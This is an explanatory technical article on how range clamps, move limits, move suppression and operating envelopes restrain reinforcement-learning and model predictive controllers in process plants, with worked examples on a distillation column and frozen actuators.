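# Move limits, rate clamps and operating envelopes on learned controllers in process plants

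## What the limits are and what they act on

Oil refineries, chemical works, paper mills and large cooling plants run under automatic control, and most keep running while engineers change the controls. When engineers connect a new controller to a live plant, they first restrict which quantities it may change, how far, and how fast. They relax these restrictions in steps as the record of good operation grows. Engineers did this long before machine learning. A learned controller gets its mapping from measurements to actions through machine learning, usually reinforcement learning (RL). The restrictions matter more for this kind of controller because no engineer wrote the mapping and reading it directly is rarely practical.

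### The layers of plant control

The basic unit of plant control is the loop. A sensor measures a temperature, a flow or a level. A controller compares the measurement with a target, the setpoint, and an actuator, most often a valve, alters the process to reduce the difference, called the error. The controlled variable (CV) is the measured result that the controller must hold at a target or within limits. The manipulated variable (MV) is the quantity the controller sets to do so. Most basic loops use the proportional-integral-derivative (PID) rule, which computes the controller's output from the present error, the accumulated past error and the error's rate of change. *Understand Advanced Process Control* (2016), an introductory article from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), gives an estimate of 5 billion PID loops worldwide.

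In a large plant these loops run in the distributed control system (DCS), the main control computers, which also accept setpoints from controllers above them. The US standards institute, NIST, describes the arrangement in its 2023 guide to the security of industrial control equipment: a supervisory controller sends setpoints to field controllers, and the field controllers drive the actuators. More layers stack on top. The usual picture of the whole comes from Qin and Badgwell (2003), in *A survey of industrial model predictive control technology*:

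| Layer | What it decides | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Plant-wide optimiser | Steady settings for each unit | Every day |
| Unit optimiser | The most economic steady state for one unit | Every hour |
| Supervisory controller | Setpoints for the basic loops | Every minute |
| Basic loops in the DCS | Valve positions and other actuator signals | Every second |

Skogestad (2022) gives nearly the same layers and names the principle behind them, separation of time scales. If a temperature loop settles well before the supervisory controller acts again, that controller can treat a new temperature setpoint as reached immediately.

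The terms MV and CV are relative to a layer, which often causes confusion. In a basic temperature loop, the CV is the temperature and the MV is a valve position. For the supervisory controller above it, the MV is the temperature setpoint and the CV is a variable further along, such as product purity. Control Global's *Plant-Wide Control Approach* describes the choice of variables that link the layers as probably more important than the design of the controllers. That choice also affects what a limit restricts. A limit on a supervisory controller's MV restricts a setpoint, but the valve underneath may still swing widely as the basic loop tracks that setpoint.

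### Where a learned controller sits

RL could in principle fill any of these layers. *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) describes work on several. In the bottom layer, many researchers keep the PID rule and use RL to tune it, or build the PID structure into the learned network. In higher layers, the learned part chooses setpoints. In one design, it sets an economic schedule for a conventional controller below it, which handles the constraints.

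The supervisory layer is the natural place to try a learned controller on a live plant, because the basic loops keep working underneath and an operator can take back the setpoints. In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Luo, Paduraru and colleagues from DeepMind, Google and the equipment maker Trane connected a learned controller at this layer to two chiller plants, which make cold water for air conditioning. Every five minutes the controller chose 12 values: temperature, flow and pressure setpoints, and the numbers of chillers, pumps and cooling towers to run. Over three-month trials, the plants used less energy than under Trane's rule-based controls, about 9% less at one site and 13% less at the other.

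Rosenthal (2026), in *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark*, used the same arrangement on a simulated distillation column. A language model writes two composition setpoints every five minutes, a rate limiter restricts how fast they change, and an ordinary control layer handles the remaining control. The model's output enters the plant at the same point as an RL policy's and is subject to the same kind of limit, although the model is a general one, not a policy trained on a column.

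### A stored policy and an online optimisation

RL produces a policy, a function that takes the current state of the plant and returns an action. Training is a repeated cycle. The policy acts, the plant (or more often a simulation of it) moves to a new state, a cost function scores the result, and an update rule adjusts the policy's parameters to favour actions that lead to lower cost. In the notation of Bloor and colleagues, the goal is

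$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}\,\phi(x_t,u_t,x_{t+1})\right]$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, $x_t$ the state, $u_t$ the action, $\phi$ the cost of one step (wasted energy, say, or distance from a target) and $\gamma$ a factor between 0 and 1 that discounts later costs. Once training stops, the function is fixed. Running it takes one quick evaluation, with no plant model and no search.

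Model predictive control (MPC), the established supervisory method, optimises while the plant runs. At each interval it uses a plant model to compute the best sequence of future moves, sends only the first to the plant, and repeats the calculation with fresh measurements. Limits on inputs and outputs are constraints inside that optimisation, so MPC can predict a violation and choose moves that avoid it. If an engineer narrows a range, the next calculation applies the new range and replans everything else around it.

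An example from a paper machine, in Forbes, Patwardhan and colleagues, in *Model Predictive Control in Industry*, shows what that replanning looks like. Two steam pressures control the moisture of the paper at two points. A disturbance pushes both moistures off target, and one steam pressure runs into its high limit. Under two separate loops, one moisture returns to its setpoint and the other stays off. Under MPC, the controller lets the first moisture fall below its setpoint, because this brings the other one closer to target. The limit on one MV has changed what the controller does with the MV that is still free. (Some operators, according to Forbes and colleagues, read this as the controller overreacting.)

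By default, a stored policy does not adjust when engineers narrow a range after training. It still returns the same output for the same inputs, and something downstream clips it to the new range. In *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning*, Reiter, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025) rate constraint handling as "inherent" in MPC and "hard to achieve" in RL, but warn that the comparison is simplified and has exceptions.

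The chiller controller is one of the exceptions. Luo and colleagues trained neural networks to predict energy use and constraint violations. At each interval, their software generated up to about 100,000 candidate actions within the action limits, dropped those predicted to violate other constraints, and usually chose the best of the rest. A new limit therefore takes effect at the next search, much as it would in MPC. The important distinction is between controllers that use a stored function and those that search online, as MPC and some learned controllers do.

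### Range, rate and choice of variables

Engineers restrict a controller's authority in three ways. A range clamp sets the lowest and highest values of a manipulated variable (MV). A move limit, also called a rate clamp, sets the largest change in an MV per control interval. Engineers can also let the controller adjust only some of the MVs and leave the rest to operators or the existing controls.

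MPC software offers all of these as ordinary settings. *Dynamic Control Tuning*, an APMonitor course page from Brigham Young University, uses LOWER and UPPER to set the range, DMAX to cap the move per cycle, and STATUS to switch a variable on or off. Its exercise gives one MV a range of 0 to 10 and a DMAX of 1.5, so crossing the full range takes seven cycles. A separate setting, DCOST, applies move suppression, a penalty on movement that a large enough benefit elsewhere in the objective can outweigh.

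The chiller trials had all of these restrictions. At one site the chiller temperature setpoints could range from 40 to 52 °F (about 4 to 11 °C) and the condenser water flow from 700 to 5,400 gallons a minute. Each continuous setpoint also had a minimum and a maximum allowed change from its previous value. Luo and colleagues did not let the controller decide the order in which the chillers start and stop, because that order can change only every few weeks and its effects play out over a far longer time than those of the other decisions.

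Move limits and rate clamps restrict what the controller sends, while the operating envelope is the region of pressures, temperatures, levels and compositions within which the plant may operate, with alarm, integrity and trip limits at its edges. Plants with serious hazards usually also have a safety instrumented system, which brings the process to a safe state when a measurement crosses a set threshold. According to NIST, this system is often independent of the control system, so that a control failure does not disable it.

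A manipulated variable (MV) can stay inside its clamp while the plant drifts out of its envelope, because the feed, the weather and worn equipment also affect the plant. Software can therefore guarantee the clamp but not the envelope. The chiller controller had 59 constraints on its actions, which software could enforce with certainty by never sending an action that broke one. It also had 24 constraints on measured conditions, which held only as far as the predictions were right.

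### The combined clamp on an invented column

The demanded action is the controller's raw output, and the applied action is what reaches the plant after every limit has acted. On a real site, several systems may handle the action between the controller and the equipment. In the chiller trials, the building management system ran its own safety checks and could alter an action before passing it on.

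When a range clamp and a move limit act together, the applied action is the demanded action clipped to an interval:

$$u_{\text{applied}} = \text{clip}\big(u_{\text{demanded}},\; \max(u_{\min},\, u_{\text{previous}}-d),\; \min(u_{\max},\, u_{\text{previous}}+d)\big)$$

Here $u_{\min}$ and $u_{\max}$ are the ends of the range, $d$ is the move limit, and $u_{\text{previous}}$ is the last *applied* value. A demand inside the interval passes through unchanged, while one outside it is set to the nearest end of the interval.

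In an invented example, a distillation column separates a liquid mixture by boiling point. A temperature loop in the plant's distributed control system holds the temperature at one point in the column by adjusting the steam that heats its base. A learned controller above that loop updates the temperature setpoint every 5 minutes to keep the product pure with as little steam as possible. The setpoint is normally 120 °C, and its full range is 112 to 128 °C. For the first trial, the engineers allow only 118 to 122 °C, a quarter of the full range, and set a move limit of 0.5 °C per update, or 6 °C an hour.

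A single setpoint is a simplification, because controlling the purity of both products takes two setpoints, which interfere with each other. The relative gain, a standard measure of this interaction, is about 36 for the simulated column that Rosenthal used. It would be 1 if the two loops were independent.

Suppose the invented column is at 120 °C and the controller demands 123 °C. The lower end of the interval is the larger of 118 and 119.5, which is 119.5. The upper end is the smaller of 122 and 120.5, which is 120.5. The applied setpoint is 120.5 °C. If the demand stays at 123 °C, the next intervals go like this:

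| Interval | Previous setpoint (°C) | Permitted interval (°C) | Applied setpoint (°C) | Binding limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120.0 | 119.5 to 120.5 | 120.5 | Move limit |
| 2 | 120.5 | 120.0 to 121.0 | 121.0 | Move limit |
| 3 | 121.0 | 120.5 to 121.5 | 121.5 | Move limit |
| 4 | 121.5 | 121.0 to 122.0 | 122.0 | Both |
| 5 | 122.0 | 121.5 to 122.0 | 122.0 | Range clamp |

A limit is binding when it is changing the applied action. For the first 15 minutes, only the move limit is binding, even though the demand of 123 °C is outside the trial range from the start. A controller with internal memory may meanwhile keep increasing its demand. This buildup, called windup, delays its response when conditions reverse.

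If an operator has left the setpoint at 117 °C before switching the controller on, the formula gives a lower end of 118 °C and an upper end of 117.5 °C, and no value satisfies both. Engineers have to decide beforehand which limit to relax in this case, or keep the controller off until the setpoint is back in range.

How often a limit binds depends on where engineers put it as well as on the controller. Rosenthal added a gate to a language-model controller. The gate simulated the effect of each proposed pair of setpoints 30 minutes ahead and blocked the pair if the result broke any of nine constraints. In one large test series it intervened 590 times, and 534 of those interventions came where the product specification sat exactly on a safety bound, which made even a well-behaved operating point unworkable. The gate also corrected 318 harmful proposals, but a raw count of interventions would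 have been a poor measure of how badly the language model was behaving.

### Two questions about a limited policy

From 120 °C, demands of 121, 123 and 128 °C all produce an applied setpoint of 120.5 °C, so an engineer who looks only at the column's setpoint record cannot tell a mild correction from an attempt to jump to the top of the full range. Luo and colleagues found a similar gap between what their learned controller would have done and what it was allowed to do. When they compared its decisions with those of the rule-based controls, they found that the rule-based controls had several times taken an action that the learned controller would also have taken if its constraints had allowed it. The team relaxed those constraints with Trane's help. This gap was about as reassuring as one could be, because the established controls were already taking the blocked actions. How much can a trial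 under tight limits show about how a learned policy would behave with more freedom?

A move limit can also put a policy in situations it seldom met in training. Suppose the column's controller trained in a simulation with no move limit, where a demand of 123 °C set the column to 123 °C. On the plant, the limit cuts the same demand to 120.5 °C, and the next measurements come from a column that has barely changed. Reiter and colleagues note that RL policies can generalise beyond their training data to some extent, but with little predictability and few guarantees. It is therefore hard to predict how this controller would act if the limits bound for many intervals in a row.

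## How model predictive control restrains its own moves

An MPC chooses its moves by minimising an objective. Engineers can restrain it by adding a penalty on movement to that objective or by ruling out large moves. Both methods slow the controller, but they affect different moves and fail in different ways.

### The objective term by term

To compare candidate sequences of moves, the controller predicts the CVs over the next $p$ intervals, the prediction horizon, and gives each sequence a cost. MathWorks' *QP Optimization Problem for Linear MPC*, part of the manual for a commercial MPC toolbox, gives the standard cost. For one MV $u$ and one CV $y$, without scale factors, it is

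$$J=\sum_{i=1}^{p} w_y^2\,(r_{k+i}-y_{k+i})^2+\sum_{i=0}^{p-1} w_u^2\,(u_{k+i}-u_{\text{target}})^2+\sum_{i=0}^{p-1} w_{\Delta}^2\,(u_{k+i}-u_{k+i-1})^2+\rho\,\varepsilon^2$$

where $k$ is the current interval. The sum weighted by $w_y$ is the tracking error, the squared gap between the predicted CV and its reference value $r$. The sum weighted by $w_u$ pulls the MV towards a preferred resting value, which helps when a plant has more MVs than CVs and the spare ones would otherwise drift. The sum weighted by $w_\Delta$ is move suppression: every change in the MV adds to the cost, in proportion to its square. The last term charges for $\varepsilon$, the amount by which the plan breaks a soft limit.

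The limits are separate conditions that the plan has to meet. In simplified form:

$$u_{\min}\le u_{k+i}\le u_{\max},\qquad |u_{k+i}-u_{k+i-1}|\le d,\qquad y_{\min}-\varepsilon\le y_{k+i}\le y_{\max}+\varepsilon$$

The conditions on $u$ are the range clamp and the move limit, which here apply to every step of the plan. The controller can relax the CV limits by $\varepsilon$ because a disturbance may leave no sequence of moves that keeps every CV within bounds.

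Controllers usually plan moves for fewer intervals than they predict. After $m$ moves, the control horizon, the plan holds the manipulated variable (MV) still while the prediction continues, so the objective function includes the slow effects of the last moves. Liu and Sharma's *Model-Predictive Control of Polyolefin Processes* applies DMC3, Aspen's commercial MPC, to a polymer reactor. DMC3 plans 8 to 14 moves for each MV, covering about half the time the process takes to settle.

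The earliest MPC algorithms handled limits in an ad hoc way. Qin and Badgwell credit engineers at Shell with writing them explicitly into the optimisation, in work first presented in 1983. This made the problem a quadratic program, with a squared cost and linear limits, which standard software solves readily. The formulation did not specify what to do when no plan satisfies every limit. Softening all the limits at once means violating each one a little, so later products rank them. For DMC3, Liu and Sharma suggest ranks 1 to 99 for safety and environmental limits and 300 to 399 for product quality, and the software relaxes the limits with the highest numbers first. Only limits on controlled variables can be relaxed this way, and the steady-state targets for manipulated variables always stay inside their ranges.

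DMC3 also has three nested ranges for each manipulated variable (MV). The operating limits bound the range the controller may currently use. The engineering limits bound the range that the engineers commissioned, and an operating limit beyond them has no effect. The validity limits bound the range in which engineers can use the variable for prediction. If the operating limits extend outside the validity limits, the controller stops moving the variable and treats it as a measured disturbance.

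### A penalty and a cap on the same move

The difference between move suppression and a move limit is easiest to see with one MV, one CV and a single move. Suppose the CV is off target by $e$, and a move $du$ shifts it by $K\,du$, where $K$ is the gain. With a suppression factor $s$, the controller minimises

$$(e-K\,du)^2+s^2\,du^2$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $du$ to zero gives $-2K(e-K\,du)+2s^2\,du=0$, and therefore

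$$du=\frac{K\,e}{K^2+s^2}$$

Gous (2011), in *A systematic approach to the tuning of multivariable Dynamic Matrix Control (DMC)*, derives the same compromise for a full plan. DMC is an early form of MPC and the ancestor of DMC3. Its basic calculation uses least squares to find the moves that best fit the desired change in the CVs. To add suppression, Gous appends one equation per move, in which the suppression factor times the move should equal zero, so the fit trades CV error against movement.

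With $K=2$, the three kinds of controller make these moves:

| Error $e$ | No restraint | Suppression, $s=2$ | Hard cap of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

Suppression halves both the large and the small move, while the cap cuts the large move to a quarter and leaves the small one unchanged. Suppression does not limit the size of a move, because the move still grows in proportion to the error. If a faulty sensor produced an error of 400, the suppressed controller would move by 100 and the capped one by 0.5. An engineer who wants to guarantee a maximum size for any single move therefore needs the cap, but suppression is better at reducing the small, constant adjustments that wear out valves.

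If the calculation repeats at every interval and the model is right, the suppressed controller moves by 1, then 0.5, then 0.25, and so on, towards a total of 2. The capped controller makes four moves of 0.5 and stops, also at 2. This total is $e/K$, which depends only on the error and the gain.

Engineers can use a move limit and a move penalty together. APMonitor's exercise uses both, with a penalty of 0.1. In the MathWorks toolbox, a new controller has a move penalty but no move limit, because every limit on MVs and CVs is off until an engineer enters a finite value. The default penalty weight is also 0.1, and MathWorks' *Tune Weights* justifies it by saying that models are never perfect and that smaller moves are usually more robust, though they make tracking worse.

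Some practitioners would rather rely on the cap. Control Global's *Operational performance criteria and the future of multivariable control* compares preset move rates to speed limits for cars, and argues for them over letting loosely managed tuning and unreliable models determine the size of moves. Some MPCs also have a minimum move size. Mark Darby, an MPC consultant interviewed by McMillan and Weiner in *Model Predictive Control*, describes this minimum as a partial remedy for valves that stick, because the controller accumulates small moves until they are large enough to shift the valve.

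### Choosing the suppression factors

Engineers can state a move limit in degrees per interval and discuss it with an operator. A suppression factor is harder to interpret because its effect depends on the gain and on the weights of the CVs. Raising the factor also has less effect when it is already large. In the one-variable case with $e=4$, raising $s$ from 0 to 2 cuts the move from 2 to 1, while raising $s$ from 8 to 10 cuts the move only from 0.12 to 0.08. Forbes and colleagues simulated a single loop with five movement weights from 0.1 to 1,000 and found that the character of the response changed only when the weight changed tenfold. Even after discarding the two most aggressive settings, an engineer would still have to choose a weight between 10 and 1,000.

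When a controller has several manipulated variables (MVs), their move suppression factors interact. More suppression on one MV leaves more error for the others to remove, so they move more. Gous reports that engineers jokingly call this the law of conservation of variability, because tuning can shift variation from one variable to another but cannot get rid of it.

Engineers usually choose move suppression factors by trial and error in a simulator. To see how consistent the results are, Gous and de Vaal, in *Using MV overshoot as a tuning metric in choosing DMC move suppression*, asked eight engineers to tune the same two simulated controllers by changing only these factors. For one variable on a distillation column, the chosen values ranged from 0.02 to 100, though six of the eight were between 1 and 10. On a reactor, the widest range was 1 to 20. Engineers with more than five years' experience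 chose more cautious values for the reactor, but there was no such pattern for the column.

Several published methods calculate the move suppression instead of leaving it to guesswork. Shridhar and Cooper's 1998 method picks the suppression that gives the controller's equations a chosen condition number, which measures how strongly a calculation magnifies small errors in its inputs. *Move suppression calculations for well conditioned MPC* reports that a popular method of this type tends to underestimate the suppression needed, and offers an exact calculation instead. Gous cites Iglesias, Sanjuán and Smith, who also found the 1998 method's settings unacceptably aggressive. They fitted a tuning equation to simulations, but it covers only one MV and one CV with a simple model.

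Another approach, from Ghazzawi and colleagues, continuously retunes the controller using its own predicted responses. Gous objects that this could cause problems when the main MVs reach their limits. The controller then has to use weaker MVs, whose models are often poor, and retuning would make it move them more aggressively. Bounds on the suppression factors would reduce the risk, but engineers would still have to choose those bounds by trial and error. Of the products that Qin and Badgwell surveyed, only Honeywell's RMPCT tuned for robustness automatically. The engineer enters an estimate of model uncertainty, and the software optimises performance for the worst case.

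Gous and de Vaal's own method relies on the fact that, when no limits bind, a larger error scales up the whole plan without changing its shape. They measure how far an MV goes past its final value before coming back, as a percentage of the final change. For one MV in a typical controller, this overshoot was 30.7% with a suppression factor of 1, 7.0% with 5, 1.3% with 9 and zero with 13. A search algorithm finds the factors that produce the overshoot the engineer asks for. They recommend 20% for aggressive control, reducing this towards zero where the model is doubtful. By this measure, most of the eight engineers had tuned the column very unevenly, with no overshoot in one MV and a great deal in the other two.

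### From the simulator to the plant

Commissioning begins offline. MathWorks advises engineers to simulate first with no limits and a perfect model, to see the effect of each weight, and then with a simulated plant that differs from the model. If performance drops badly, it recommends roughly doubling the move penalties, halving the other weights and testing again. Qin and Badgwell describe similar tests in industry, where engineers vary the gains and dynamics of the most important models and check how the controller responds to violations of major constraints. They add that even thorough simulation usually misses some scenarios.

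Liu and Sharma suggest starting with a suppression factor of about 0.1 for a flow setpoint, 0.2 for a temperature setpoint, and 0.4 for pressure and feed rate, which engineers do not want to move quickly. Gous advises erring on the sluggish side, because a slow controller does less harm than one that sets the plant cycling. In Gous and de Vaal's experience, however, engineers on most projects begin with aggressive values and then detune the controller on the plant.

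Before the controller moves anything, engineers usually run it in open loop, where it reads live measurements and makes predictions but its outputs aren't sent to the plant. *Virtual Commissioning for Advanced Control* (ICALEPCS, 2023) describes a careful version of this for an MPC. The team tested the code against a simulated process, added the industrial computer that would carry its commands, and then connected it to live plant data without letting it send commands. Finally, they fed live data into the simulation and had the controller run the simulation in closed loop.

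Engineers then close the loop on the plant and retune. Darby, Harmse and Nikolaou, in *MPC*, say this phase takes two to three weeks and that 50 to 70% of the effort goes into the models rather than the tuning. Some combinations of limits occur only at certain times of year, so a commissioning team may never see them.

### What more suppression cannot repair

When a new controller misbehaves, the quickest remedy is more suppression, and for some faults it works. Suppose the model's gain is 2 but the plant's real gain is 4. Without suppression, an error of 4 leads to a move of 2, which shifts the CV by 8 and leaves an error of −4. The next move reverses the first, and the plant cycles indefinitely. With $s=2$, the first move is 1 and the CV reaches its target. Similarly, when Gous and de Vaal doubled every gain in their reactor simulation, aggressive settings tended to start a cycle, while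 the least aggressive did not.

Suppression only slows the effects of other faults. If the real gain is −2, every move increases the error. The error grows by half at each interval with $s=2$ and by a tenth with $s=6$, and more suppression slows the growth further but never reverses it.

Darby warned McMillan and Weiner, "You can't just increase move suppression." This is because many industrial MPCs plan in two steps at each interval. A steady-state optimiser first decides where the MVs and CVs should come to rest, using prices, limits and the model's steady-state gains (how far each CV eventually shifts per unit change in each MV). A second optimiser then plans the moves that lead there. Suppression affects only the second step. In the DMC equations that Gous sets out, an extra condition with a very large weight forces the planned moves to add up to the change that the steady-state optimiser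 has chosen. More suppression spreads that change over more intervals but doesn't alter the total, which is wrong if the gains are wrong. Feedback does not correct this by itself, because the controller shifts its predictions to match each new measurement but keeps the same gains.

This problem can be severe when two MVs have nearly the same effect. Suppose that, according to the model, raising the first MV by one unit raises the first CV by 1 and the second by 0.96, while raising the second MV by one unit raises them by 0.96 and 1. Liu and Sharma use these gains as an example of a nearly singular model, one whose equations barely distinguish the two MVs. To raise the first CV by 1 and leave the second unchanged, a controller using this model would raise the first MV by 12.8 and lower the second by 12.2. If all four gains in the real plant are 1, the CVs can only move together, and these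 moves raise both by about 0.5. The controller then calculates almost the same moves again. The MVs keep drifting apart, though more slowly with suppression, until one reaches the end of its range.

Darby and colleagues call this exploiting a fictitious degree of freedom. It usually becomes a problem when the main MVs are at their limits and the optimiser has to use weaker ones, so a tight range can expose a model error that would have had no effect with a wide one. The problem gets worse as controllers get bigger. One repair is to fix the ratio between the gains so that the optimiser no longer treats the two MVs as independent. DMC3 computes relative gains to help engineers find such pairs, and recommends review and repair above 20. Rosenthal's simulated column, with a relative gain of about 36, would be well above that threshold.

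### A limit that changes the whole plan

Limits inside the optimisation affect every move in the plan, including moves made long before a limit binds. Suppose a measured change in feed means that the invented column from the previous section will need a setpoint of 122 °C in 20 minutes. At 0.5 °C per update, the climb from 120 °C takes four updates, so an MPC with that move limit in its optimisation can start climbing at once. A policy trained without the limit may have learned to wait until the last update, because in its simulation one jump was enough. (Training with the limit in place can change that.)

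When one MV reaches a limit, the optimisation also uses the MVs that are still free to compensate, as on the paper machine in the previous section. For example, suppose two MVs have gains of 2 and 1 on the same CV, each has a suppression factor of 1, and the error is 4. The optimal moves are 1.33 and 0.67. If an engineer caps the first move at 0.5, the optimisation raises the second to 1.5, and the remaining error is 1.5. If a learned policy reproduces the uncapped moves perfectly and the engineer applies the same cap to its output, the first move drops to 0.5, the second stays at 0.67, and the remaining error is 2.33. The policy catches up by responding to that larger error at the next interval, but it never adjusts the free MV in advance to compensate for the cap. An MPC has the same weakness when a downstream cap isn't included in its optimisation.

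## Starting with a few variables and running with some out of service

A supervisory controller seldom has all its manipulated variables available. Engineers switch them on in groups during commissioning, and later an operator may take back control of a loop or a valve may stick. Whenever some are unavailable, the controller has a different problem to solve, usually with the same targets but fewer ways to reach them.

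### Counting degrees of freedom

A controller's degrees of freedom are the number of manipulated variables (MVs) it can move minus the number of controlled variables (CVs) it has to hold at a fixed value. A CV with only a high and a low limit uses no degrees of freedom while it stays between them. Once it reaches a limit and the controller has to hold it there, it uses one, just as a CV with a target does.

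Suppose an MPC on a distillation column can move three MVs: the flow of liquid returned to the top, a temperature setpoint near the base, and the column pressure. Holding two product purities at target leaves one degree of freedom, which the optimiser uses to lower the pressure and save steam. If the column then comes close to flooding, where rising vapour holds up the liquid, the flooding limit binds and removes the last degree of freedom, so only one steady state meets every requirement. If an operator then takes over the pressure, the controller has two MVs for three requirements and must relax one of the requirements.

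Ramírez, Ruiz and colleagues (1997), in *Fluidized Catalytic Cracking Unit Advanced Control*, describe an MPC project at YPF's La Plata refinery in Argentina. They point out that a linear program, the usual method for choosing economic steady-state targets, settles at as many limits as it has manipulated variables (MVs). When an MV drops out, the controller therefore can no longer hold the process at all of those limits, unless the lost MV was already at the end of its range.

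### Bringing variables in and dropping them

On a large unit, engineers first choose between one controller and several. At La Plata, engineers divided the cracking unit among three MPCs: one for the reactor, regenerator and main fractionator, one for the gas plant, and one for a single column that removes propane. Darby and colleagues suggest that sites with few control engineers also start with separate controllers, then merge them once the staff have experience with them.

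Separate controllers coordinate less well than a merged one, which plans all their moves together. Darby explained to McMillan and Weiner that an MV of the upstream controller can enter the downstream one as a measured disturbance, but the downstream controller uses only the MV's current value, not its planned moves. But Forbes and colleagues warn that when variables drop out of a large controller, the remaining MVs are more likely to move unexpectedly.

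Each variable in a controller has its own on/off status, so engineers can start with only a few switched on. They might switch on two MVs and the CVs those mainly affect, watch for a few days, and then add more. The operator still controls any MV that is off. The MPC can treat that MV as a measured disturbance, which means it predicts the effects of the operator's changes but cannot plan moves for the MV itself.

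The same mechanism handles the loss of a variable. Before each calculation, the MPC reads the status of the loops below it. If a loop's valve is already fully open, the MPC can move the loop's setpoint in one direction only. If the loop is in manual, the operator is setting the valve directly and the setpoint has no effect, so the MPC drops the MV. A stuck valve is harder to handle because the loop's status may still show automatic even though changing the setpoint no longer moves the valve.

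Engineers can also mark a variable as critical, meaning the controller should not run without it. In two widely used products, Aspen's DMC-plus and Honeywell's RMPCT, the controller switches off immediately if a critical CV measurement fails. If a non-critical measurement fails, the controller carries on using the model's prediction instead, and RMPCT drops the CV if the fault lasts. Boder writes in *Switching off*, an article on why operators disable advanced controls, that operators at most plants can drop and restore non-critical variables themselves.

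Levels are obvious candidates for critical status because a tank with unequal flows in and out keeps filling or emptying. Darby and colleagues note that many MPCs switch off anyway if they cannot find a steady state that balances a level. But each added critical variable makes the controller more likely to switch off. If ten critical variables are each available 99% of the time and fail independently, all ten are available only about 90% of the time.

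A large controller can be divided into sub-controllers, which share a model but can be switched off separately, to limit how much goes off at once. Boder reports that operators facing a problem tend to switch off the whole controller instead of isolating the faulty part, so large controllers are off more than they need to be. When the MPC is off, the DCS can run a fall-back scheme, which may connect the basic loops differently than under MPC.

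### Why the remaining moves have to change

A small example shows why a controller cannot just leave out the missing MV and send the other moves as planned. Take two MVs and two CVs, all measured as changes from their present values:

$$y_1=u_1+0.9\,u_2,\qquad y_2=0.9\,u_1+u_2$$

The aim is to raise $y_1$ by 1 and keep $y_2$ unchanged. With two MVs and two targets there are no spare degrees of freedom, so the only solution is $u_1=5.26$ and $u_2=-4.74$. As in the nearly singular model of the previous section, the moves are large and their effects mostly cancel.

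Suppose an operator has put $u_2$ in manual, so it stays at zero. The controller can still send $u_1=5.26$, or it can recompute $u_1$ by least squares, which minimises $(1-u_1)^2+(0.9\,u_1)^2$ and gives $u_1=1/1.81=0.55$.

| Case | $u_1$ | $u_2$ | $y_1$ | $y_2$ | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both MVs available | 5.26 | −4.74 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| $u_2$ frozen, $u_1$ as planned | 5.26 | 0 | 5.26 | 4.74 | 40.6 |
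| $u_2$ frozen, $u_1$ recomputed | 0.55 | 0 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| No move at all | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Sending half of the original plan is far worse than doing nothing. Recomputing the plan cannot reach both targets, but it roughly halves the error. An engineer who cares mostly about $y_1$ can give it more weight, which pushes $u_1$ towards 1.

Feedback does not necessarily fix the original plan. Suppose the controller measures $y_1=5.26$ and $y_2=4.74$ and recalculates, still assuming that both MVs work. The errors are now −4.26 and −4.74, and the moves that would correct them are zero for $u_1$ and −4.74 for $u_2$. The controller therefore leaves $u_1$ where it is and again commands the move that $u_2$ cannot make, and it will keep doing so at every interval.

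A missing MV does more harm when the variables interact strongly. If the two coefficients of 0.9 were 0.2, the full solution would be $u_1=1.04$ and $u_2=-0.21$. Sending $u_1$ alone would then give outputs of 1.04 and 0.21, which most operators could accept.

Losing a measurement can also leave the controller with an ill-conditioned problem. In 1988, Grosdidier, Froisy and Hammann simulated the regenerator of a cracking unit with a failed oxygen analyser. The failure left the controller with two temperatures that respond to the MVs in almost the same way. The controller made erratic moves unless a supervisory routine detected the problem and dropped the lower-priority temperature. Engineers cannot check all such cases beforehand, since ten MVs and ten CVs that can each be on or off give over a million combinations. Some MPC products therefore test the remaining problem at every control interval.

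### A learned policy with one output missing

A learned policy usually returns all its actions together, and a stored one does not adjust the others when one is frozen or capped. Even if it has learned the two-by-two plant perfectly, it still returns 5.26 and −4.74, and freezing the second output produces the worst row of the table. A learned controller that searches online, like the chiller controller of Luo and colleagues, can avoid this by holding the frozen action fixed in every candidate it considers, but a stored policy needs another remedy.

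"Masking" can mean only that the software discards the output for the unavailable MV, which is the problem to be solved. The policy also needs the mask as an input, with an availability flag for each MV, and it has to train with different flags so that it learns to return 5.26 in one case and 0.55 in the other. It also needs the position at which the MV is frozen, because the best $u_1$ depends on it. If the operator has set $u_2$ to −2, for example, the best $u_1$ is 2.54.

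Training with randomly frozen actuators and no flag is simpler, but it can worsen control when all the actuators work. Suppose the policy must choose the same moves whether or not $u_2$ is working, and $u_2$ is frozen in one training episode out of ten. The moves with the lowest average squared error are $u_1=0.98$ and $u_2=-0.47$. When both MVs work, these moves bring the plant to 0.55 and 0.40, far from the target of 1 and 0. Reaching the target takes large opposing moves, which cause such large errors when $u_2$ is frozen that the policy learns to avoid them even if failures are rare.

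The closest experiments are in robotics, with locked or weakened joints in place of frozen MVs. *Cerebellar-Inspired Residual Control for Fault Recovery* (2026) trained a comparison policy on simulated robots with a random fault in 80% of episodes and no fault labels. This policy did better on average over the training conditions than one trained without faults, but it did worse under some later faults. The faults were weakened or delayed actuators, extra mass, more joint damping and changed friction, so this is only indirect evidence about a frozen MV. It does suggest that training on a mixture of faults may not help with every fault in it.

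Training also has to freeze the actuator at realistic moments. *Saving the Limping* (2022) locked the joints of a simulated four-legged robot partway through its walk, because the robot's state at the moment of failure can greatly alter the result. It then tested the policy on a real robot. A plant valve can likewise stick in the middle of a large move, far from its normal position.

A policy without a flag can sometimes infer what is missing from how the plant responds. In *CAPABLE* (2026), Pham and colleagues trained a policy with memory to open a drawer with a robot arm whose joints failed permanently or intermittently. *Joint-Health-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control Under Actuator Degradation* (2026) makes the inference explicit, using software that estimates the condition of the joints from recent actions and observations and gives the estimate to the policy.

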